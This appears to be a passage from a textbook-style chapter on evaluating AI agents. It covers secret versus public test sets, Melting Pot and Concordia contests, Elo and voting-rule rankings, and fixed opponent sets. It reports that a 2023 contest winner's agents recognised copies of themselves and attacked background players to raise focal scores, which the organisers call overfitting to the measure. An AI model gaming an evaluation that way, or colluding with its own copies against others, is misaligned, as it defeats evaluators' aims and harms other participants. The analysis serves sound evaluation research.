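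The private games are deliberately harder than the public ones and different in kind. This makes it hard for designers to prepare for them, as in Whiteson and colleagues' secret design, but it also makes the scores harder to interpret. If an agent does well on the public games and badly on the private ones, the cause could be memorisation, greater difficulty or unfamiliar rules. To separate memorisation from the other causes, the organisers would need some hidden games from the same distribution as the public set.

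*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports scores close to the maximum on all 25 public games in July 2026, with models that included GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers hid the names of the benchmark and its games from the agents, but the models were released after the games became public and might have recognised them from the screen. The paper therefore limits its conclusion to the public set and gives no scores for the hidden games.

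### Secrecy and outside checking

Keeping a test private also hides its faults from outsiders. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) summarises two checks of SWE-bench that depended on access to the tasks. In one, reviewers found that 32.67% of successful repairs were for tasks whose problem report or comments already contained the solution. In the other, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed and blamed faulty tests for 59.4% of the failures. The first fault inflates agents' scores and the second lowers them. If the tasks had been private, outsiders would have had to rely on the organiser to find either fault, and they could not have judged whether the tasks resembled the work they wanted an agent to do.

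When an algorithm generates the scenarios, an organiser can have most of the benefits of both. Under the open design, the organiser publishes the generator, waits until the policies are final, draws new seeds and publishes them with the scores. Outsiders can inspect the distribution beforehand and repeat the test afterwards. This suits games such as those in Procgen, although it does not prevent an agent from fitting a generator that represents the real task badly. Chen and colleagues' disguises apply a similar idea to human-made tasks by using a new random seed to give the same project a new set of names. But a disguise does not hide the underlying bug, so a model that has memorised how the repair works may still benefit.

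For tasks that people have to write or collect, the organiser can keep each set secret until it has been used and then release it. *Dive into Deep Learning (2021)*, a textbook, recommends keeping several test sets for a series of contests and turning each one into a validation set after its round. Once a set is released, other researchers can look for faults in its tasks, and designers can practise on them. The organiser has to pay for new tasks every round, and must rerun older agents on them to tell whether a higher score means a better agent or an easier test.

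## Scenarios that contain other agents

Replacing hand-made tasks after every round of testing takes a lot of work. If the tasks involve several agents, an organiser can make new scenarios more easily by keeping the world and changing the other agents in it. Leibo and colleagues built Melting Pot on this idea. They compare designing a new test environment to writing a new computer game, whereas reinforcement learning can produce new co-players with much less human labour.

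### A new partner makes a new task

Suppose two robots meet in a narrow corridor and each has to keep to its own left or right. If one keeps left and the other keeps right, they collide and earn 0. Otherwise they pass and earn 1. A robot trained with partners that keep left will also keep left and always earn 1 with them. The same policy always earns 0 with partners that keep right, even though the corridor, controls and reward are unchanged.

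From the trained robot's point of view, its partner is part of the environment. If a partner without memory chooses action $b$ in state $s$ with probability $\rho(b \mid s)$, the robot's own action $a$ leads to the next state $s'$ with probability

$$T_\rho(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \rho(b \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

where $T$ is the physical rule that combines both actions. A different partner $\rho$ gives a different transition rule and therefore a different scenario. The robot cannot see $\rho$, so the partner's policy is a hidden context, like gravity for the hopping robot. There may be no single policy that is best with every partner, although a robot with memory could learn a partner's habit from their first meeting.

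### How Melting Pot builds a scenario

A Melting Pot scenario combines a substrate, or physical game world, with a background population of agents that fill some of its player slots. The agents being tested, called the focal population, can train in the substrate without limit but never meet the background agents before the test. The 2021 version had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios, with two to 16 players.

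The designers trained the background agents with special rewards for particular behaviours and sometimes joined several behaviours with a short script. In Clean Up, players earn reward by harvesting fruit, which stops growing if nobody cleans a nearby river. One background agent, for example, cleans only when others are cleaning.

The score of a focal population is the average return of the focal players. For a scenario $S$ with $N$ players, of whom $m$ are focal, it is

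$$\bar{R}(f \mid S) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\ \text{focal}} R_i(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_N)\Big]$$

Here $R_i$ is the expected return of player $i$ when the players follow the policies $\pi_1$ to $\pi_N$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is over random draws of these policies, from the focal population $f$ for focal players and from the background population for everyone else. The sum includes only the focal players, so background players affect the score only by changing the focal players' returns.

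In resident mode, focal players outnumber background players, and the scenario usually tests whether the focal players can keep cooperating when a few unfamiliar players are present. In visitor mode, background players are the majority, and a focal player may have to infer and follow their conventions. A policy that only harvests fruit could do very well in Clean Up as a lone visitor among cleaners, but it would do badly as a resident because most of the group would then leave the river dirty. A universalisation test gives every player a copy of the same policy.

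Leibo and colleagues motivate these modes with the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, and the share may change from day to day. It also can't choose which of its cars will meet.

The tester draws each focal player's policy independently from $f$. Suppose a group of seven learns to play Clean Up with two agents that always clean and five that always harvest. If the tester fills all seven places with independent draws from this group, the chance of drawing no cleaner is $(5/7)^7$, or about 9%. A training method therefore cannot rely on a fixed division of labour. Agents can still divide the work during the episode, but each must be able to take whichever role is missing.

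### Training for the group's reward

An obvious way to train cooperative agents is to reward each one for the group's average return. Leibo and colleagues trained three types of agent this way and compared them with versions rewarded for their own return. Overall, the agents rewarded for the group's return did worse in the test scenarios.

In Stag Hunt, where cooperation pays only if others cooperate, two of the three types of agent scored about as well in training with the group's reward as with their own. In testing, the versions trained for the group's reward scored closer to random play. They had practised only with cooperators, so they hadn't learned to protect themselves from players who exploit cooperation. In Clean Up, however, only agents trained for the group's reward learned to do significantly better than random play.

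Lack of robustness is one possible reason for the lower average. Another is that when all players share a reward, an agent may earn it without contributing, which makes useful behaviour harder to learn. The Stag Hunt results are better evidence of overfitting to partners because the training scores were similar.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios and ran each training three times instead of once. Agents trained for the group's reward again did worse overall, but this time they did best on several substrates, including versions of Stag Hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. The simplest of the three algorithms moved from last place to first, probably because the researchers had added a component that rescales rewards. The finding about group reward is therefore better supported as an average over the suite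 than as a rule for any one game.

### The 2023 contest and its objective

A public contest in 2023 used four Melting Pot substrates. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, define its objective, the cooperative intelligence of a training method $F$, as

$$CI(F) = \int \bar{R}\big(F(\mathcal{M}) \mid S\big)\, dP(S)$$

where $F(\mathcal{M})$ is the population that the method produces for substrate $\mathcal{M}$, $S$ is a scenario in that substrate, and $P$ is a distribution over scenarios that offer opportunities to cooperate. This is the true objective $J$ again, with the partners included in the scenario. Nobody can list every such scenario, so the organisers replaced the integral with an average over scenarios they had made. They divided the contest into three phases.

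| Phase | Scenarios | Episodes | What teams could learn | Teams | Above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 4 | scores and the background agents' code | 73 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 held-out | 20 | scores, for ten days | 23 | 8 |
| Final | all 51 held-out | 80 | nothing before submissions closed | 23 | 8 |

The final 51 scenarios included the 12 practice scenarios, three from each substrate. Teams had already adjusted their agents to scores on those 12 and could use the scores to decide what to enter in the final, so the final average was not an independent check. The possible bias is limited, though. If a team's adjustments raised its average on the 12 by 0.10 and did nothing elsewhere, its average over all 51 would rise by about 0.02. Ranking the teams on only the 39 unused scenarios would have removed this bias.

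Another source of upward bias in the final was that each team could enter up to three agents and only its best score counted. If three agents are equally good and their scores have independent errors of the same size, the best score will be too high by about 0.85 standard errors on average. Running 80 episodes reduces those errors, but the final still samples only four substrates from the situations in which agents might have to cooperate.

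### Winning by recognising one's own side

The winning entry was a set of hand-written rules for each substrate, with no machine learning. Some rules let focal players recognise one another. In Territory: Rooms, where players earn reward by claiming walls, every focal player began with the same sequence of turns and beam shots. A neighbour that did something else had to be a background player, and the focal players then tried to attack it when they could reach it.

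In Clean Up, the winner's agents lined up along one wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water became cleaners and the others at the wall became harvesters. Independent sampling prevents a team from assigning roles in advance, but copies of one program could still assign them by position during the episode.

This behaviour raised agents' scores without serving the contest's aim. The organisers chose scenarios in which an agent could achieve its goals while helping the group, but they scored only the focal players' returns. In one episode, two focal agents eliminated the only background agent and then shared the territory. Trivedi and colleagues report that teams with high focal returns often left the background players with low ones, especially when the policies were hand-written.

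They describe this as overfitting to the contest's measure. More held-out scenarios would not have fixed it, because attacking strangers can raise the score in new scenarios too. For future contests, they recommend using several measures of social welfare and ranking teams separately on each substrate. The top two teams had done so well on some substrates that they could do very badly on others and still finish on top.

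### Language-model agents in the Concordia contest

The 2024 contest tested language-model agents in Concordia, a text-based simulator in which another language-model program, the game master, decides what happens after each action. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes five substrates, in which agents haggled over fruit, agreed on a pub with friends, decided whether to join a strike, negotiated an alliance between villages or played social-dilemma games on a reality show.

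All 25 teams had to use the same model, Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters. They submitted only the code around it, such as memory, calculations and instructions for reasoning. This stopped richer teams from buying an advantage and meant the scores compared agent designs. However, the scores apply to designs built around one small model from 2024, and a stronger model might change both the scores and their ranking.

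The organisers rescaled the scores in each scenario so that 0 was the lowest theoretically possible and 1 the highest. The agents' mean score was 0.426, with a standard error of 0.005. That standard error understates the uncertainty of a claim about cooperation in general, because there were only 14 held-out scenarios and performance varied greatly between them. If the average scores for different scenarios had a standard deviation of 0.2, for example, 14 independently drawn scenarios would give a standard error of about 0.053.

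According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, 15 of the 25 submissions did better than the organisers' best ready-made agent. Smith and colleagues found that only five were significantly better than this kind of baseline, which they call the rational agent. Both counts can be correct because many entries were only slightly ahead.

Several entrants said their agents scored much higher in development than in the final. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agents may have overfitted to the development scenarios. But the final also included some deliberately uncooperative partners, while the development partners were cooperative. Some entrants also complained that the organisers changed the evaluation model during the contest, which made earlier scores harder to compare. To isolate overfitting, the organisers would need to run the final agents on new scenarios with the same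 model and kinds of partners as in development.

Two teams again entered agents that tried to recognise copies of themselves. Sherlock changed strategy when it found copies, and Secret AIgent used copy detection to encourage cooperation. They finished 23rd and 20th of 26 on the held-out scenarios, counting the baseline, so recognising copies was not enough to win here.

### Rankings when scores are not comparable

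A return of 10 may be excellent in one game and poor in another, so averaging raw returns gives too much weight to games with large rewards. Rescaling the returns requires a sensible top and bottom for each scenario. Melting Pot took these from the best and worst agents available, but Agapiou and colleagues found that this could give misleading scores. In the game Coins, a random agent did so badly that every trained agent looked good by comparison, although none had learned to cooperate. In one cooking scenario, a random agent beat every other agent because it stayed out of the way of the competent background players.

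The Concordia organisers therefore ranked agents mainly by Elo, a rating system from chess. If agents $i$ and $j$ have ratings $r_i$ and $r_j$, the predicted probability that $i$ beats $j$ is

$$\hat{p}_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}$$

After each comparison, the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, and both change more if the result was unexpected. Only the order of the two scores matters, so different scenarios can use different scales.

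A ranking that counts wins but ignores the size of each difference can favor the agent with the lower average return. Suppose agent A scores 0.42 and agent B scores 0.40 in eight scenarios, while in the other six A scores 0.10 and B scores 0.80. A wins more comparisons, but its average is 0.28 and B's is 0.57. The ranking therefore can't be used to estimate the average return that an agent will earn.

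The organisers also applied voting rules from *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), which treats tasks as voters that rank the agents. Under Copeland's rule, for instance, an agent gets one point for each rival it beats in a majority of comparisons. On the held-out scenarios, the entry Megamind came first by both Elo and Copeland's rule, beating all 25 rivals under the latter. Several of the places below it differed between the rules.

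### When the entrants are the test

The five leading entries and the rational-agent baseline then played in scenarios with one another. The table gives the organisers' recalculated Elo ratings, with each agent's place in brackets.

| Agent | Held-out scenarios, 26 agents | Finalists' games, 6 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Megamind | 1588 (1st) | 1433 (6th) |
| Fluffyagent | 1577 (2nd) | 1538 (2nd) |
| Super_agent | 1566 (3rd) | 1476 (4th) |
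| Cgcal | 1564 (4th) | 1561 (1st) |
| Loss-aversion agent | 1562 (5th) | 1533 (3rd) |
| Rational agent | 1477 (16th) | 1459 (5th) |

Cgcal, which tried to find common ground with others while considering its own expected profit, won the contest. On the held-out scenarios, Elo ratings had implied a 53% chance that Megamind would beat Cgcal. Among the finalists, they implied a 68% chance that Cgcal would beat Megamind. The three voting rules also ranked Cgcal first, but they ranked Megamind fourth, so Megamind's last place under Elo depends partly on the rating method.

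Some of the change may be chance, but a change of partners can reverse an order even without any noise. Let $E$ be the set of other entrants, and $R_\rho(\pi)$ the expected return of policy $\pi$ with partner $\rho$. If every partner is equally likely, the test estimates

$$J_E(\pi) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{\rho \in E} R_\rho(\pi)$$

Suppose a trusting agent scores 0.9 with cooperative partners and 0.1 with exploiters, while a wary agent scores 0.7 and 0.5. If a share $q$ of the entrants are exploiters, the trusting agent averages $0.9 - 0.8q$ and the wary agent averages $0.7 - 0.2q$. The trusting agent does better if fewer than a third of the entrants are exploiters, and the wary agent does better if more are, so their ranking can reverse without either agent changing.

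The case for a held-out score assumes that test scenarios come from a fixed distribution that represents the agent's intended use. In the finalists' games, the distribution depended on who entered and who qualified. Those games can show which agent did best in that group, but predicting performance with customers or other companies' agents requires evidence that such partners behave like the finalists. In use, the distribution may also depend on the agent's policy, since a negotiator known to be trusting could attract people who want to exploit it.

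### Copies and cycles

Elo can also mislead when agents beat one another in a cycle. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with three Go programs. One version of AlphaGo beat another 70% of the time, the second version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the first version 60% of the time. Elo predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings, because a single number per program cannot represent a cycle.

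They also show that adding copies of an agent can raise the rating of any agent that beats it. Suppose one agent always plays rock, one always plays paper and one always plays scissors, and then a second scissors player joins. If a draw counts as half a win, their average scores against the others change as follows.

| Agent | Before the copy | After the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.50 | 0.67 |
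| Paper | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Scissors | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Rock now looks best, although no agent has improved. Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging, which weights opponents by an equilibrium of a game where two players each choose an agent to compete for them. Here, the two scissors agents would share one third of the weight, and every agent's score would return to 0.50.

Nash averaging is defined only for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, so it does not cover negotiations like those in Concordia. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) proposes a method that is also unaffected by copies and applies to more general games. Ranked Pairs, one of the voting rules used in Concordia, picks the same winner when copies are added to a standard election. But when *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) added eight copies to a simulated field of eight agents, ranking errors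 generally increased, particularly for the top three places.

Ignoring copies is sometimes wrong. If most of an agent's future partners will run the same model, that model should have most of the weight in the test. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* raises a similar objection about tasks, that an evaluator cannot repeat a task to give it more importance if copies have no effect. A tester should keep copies that reflect how common a type of partner will be and remove those that reflect who happened to enter a contest.

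### From a live contest to a fixed set of opponents

A later contest relied even more on its entrants to supply the other players. *MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a 2025 competition in which 76 teams submitted 944 language-model agents to play four games, mostly against one another. For the final stage, the organisers froze the agents and reset their ratings.

In Secret Mafia, a game of hidden roles, half of the final games contained at least one invalid action. The top-ranked agent among the smaller models made errors in four of its 130 games, but its opponents made errors in 129 of them, and 61 games ended because of an opponent's error. Games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with eight to 12 in a normal game. The organisers concluded that an agent could gain a high rank largely by surviving other agents' mistakes. Such a rank is weak evidence of how well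 the agent would deceive opponents that follow the rules, or detect their deception.

The rankings were easier to interpret in Colonel Blotto, where players divide troops between battlefields. The top three agents in that game caused no fatal errors in 446 games. The repeated prisoner's dilemma also had no recorded errors, but this was partly because the software replaced every invalid move with "cooperate".

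Entrants also overfitted to their training opponents. One team's agents learned to exploit particular troop allocations in Colonel Blotto and to always defect in the prisoner's dilemma. The organisers suggest training against a wider and more systematically varied set of opponents than any team had used.

The organisers released a fixed set of opponents, the MindGames Reference Set, to make later results comparable. It contains three leading teams' agents for Colonel Blotto, Codenames and the prisoner's dilemma, and four for Secret Mafia. The organisers selected these agents for their high ratings and low error rates. A new agent plays a set schedule against them, including 30 games of Colonel Blotto and 96 of Secret Mafia, and only the new agent's rating changes.

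The fixed opponents, like Melting Pot's background population, keep a score from depending on who enters next. But they are public, so a designer can train an agent against them until the test measures how well it exploits those few policies. They are also all small models from 2025, so a high score may be weak evidence of how well an agent plays against newer ones. An organiser could keep the public set for practice and draw the final opponents from a hidden, regularly updated population.
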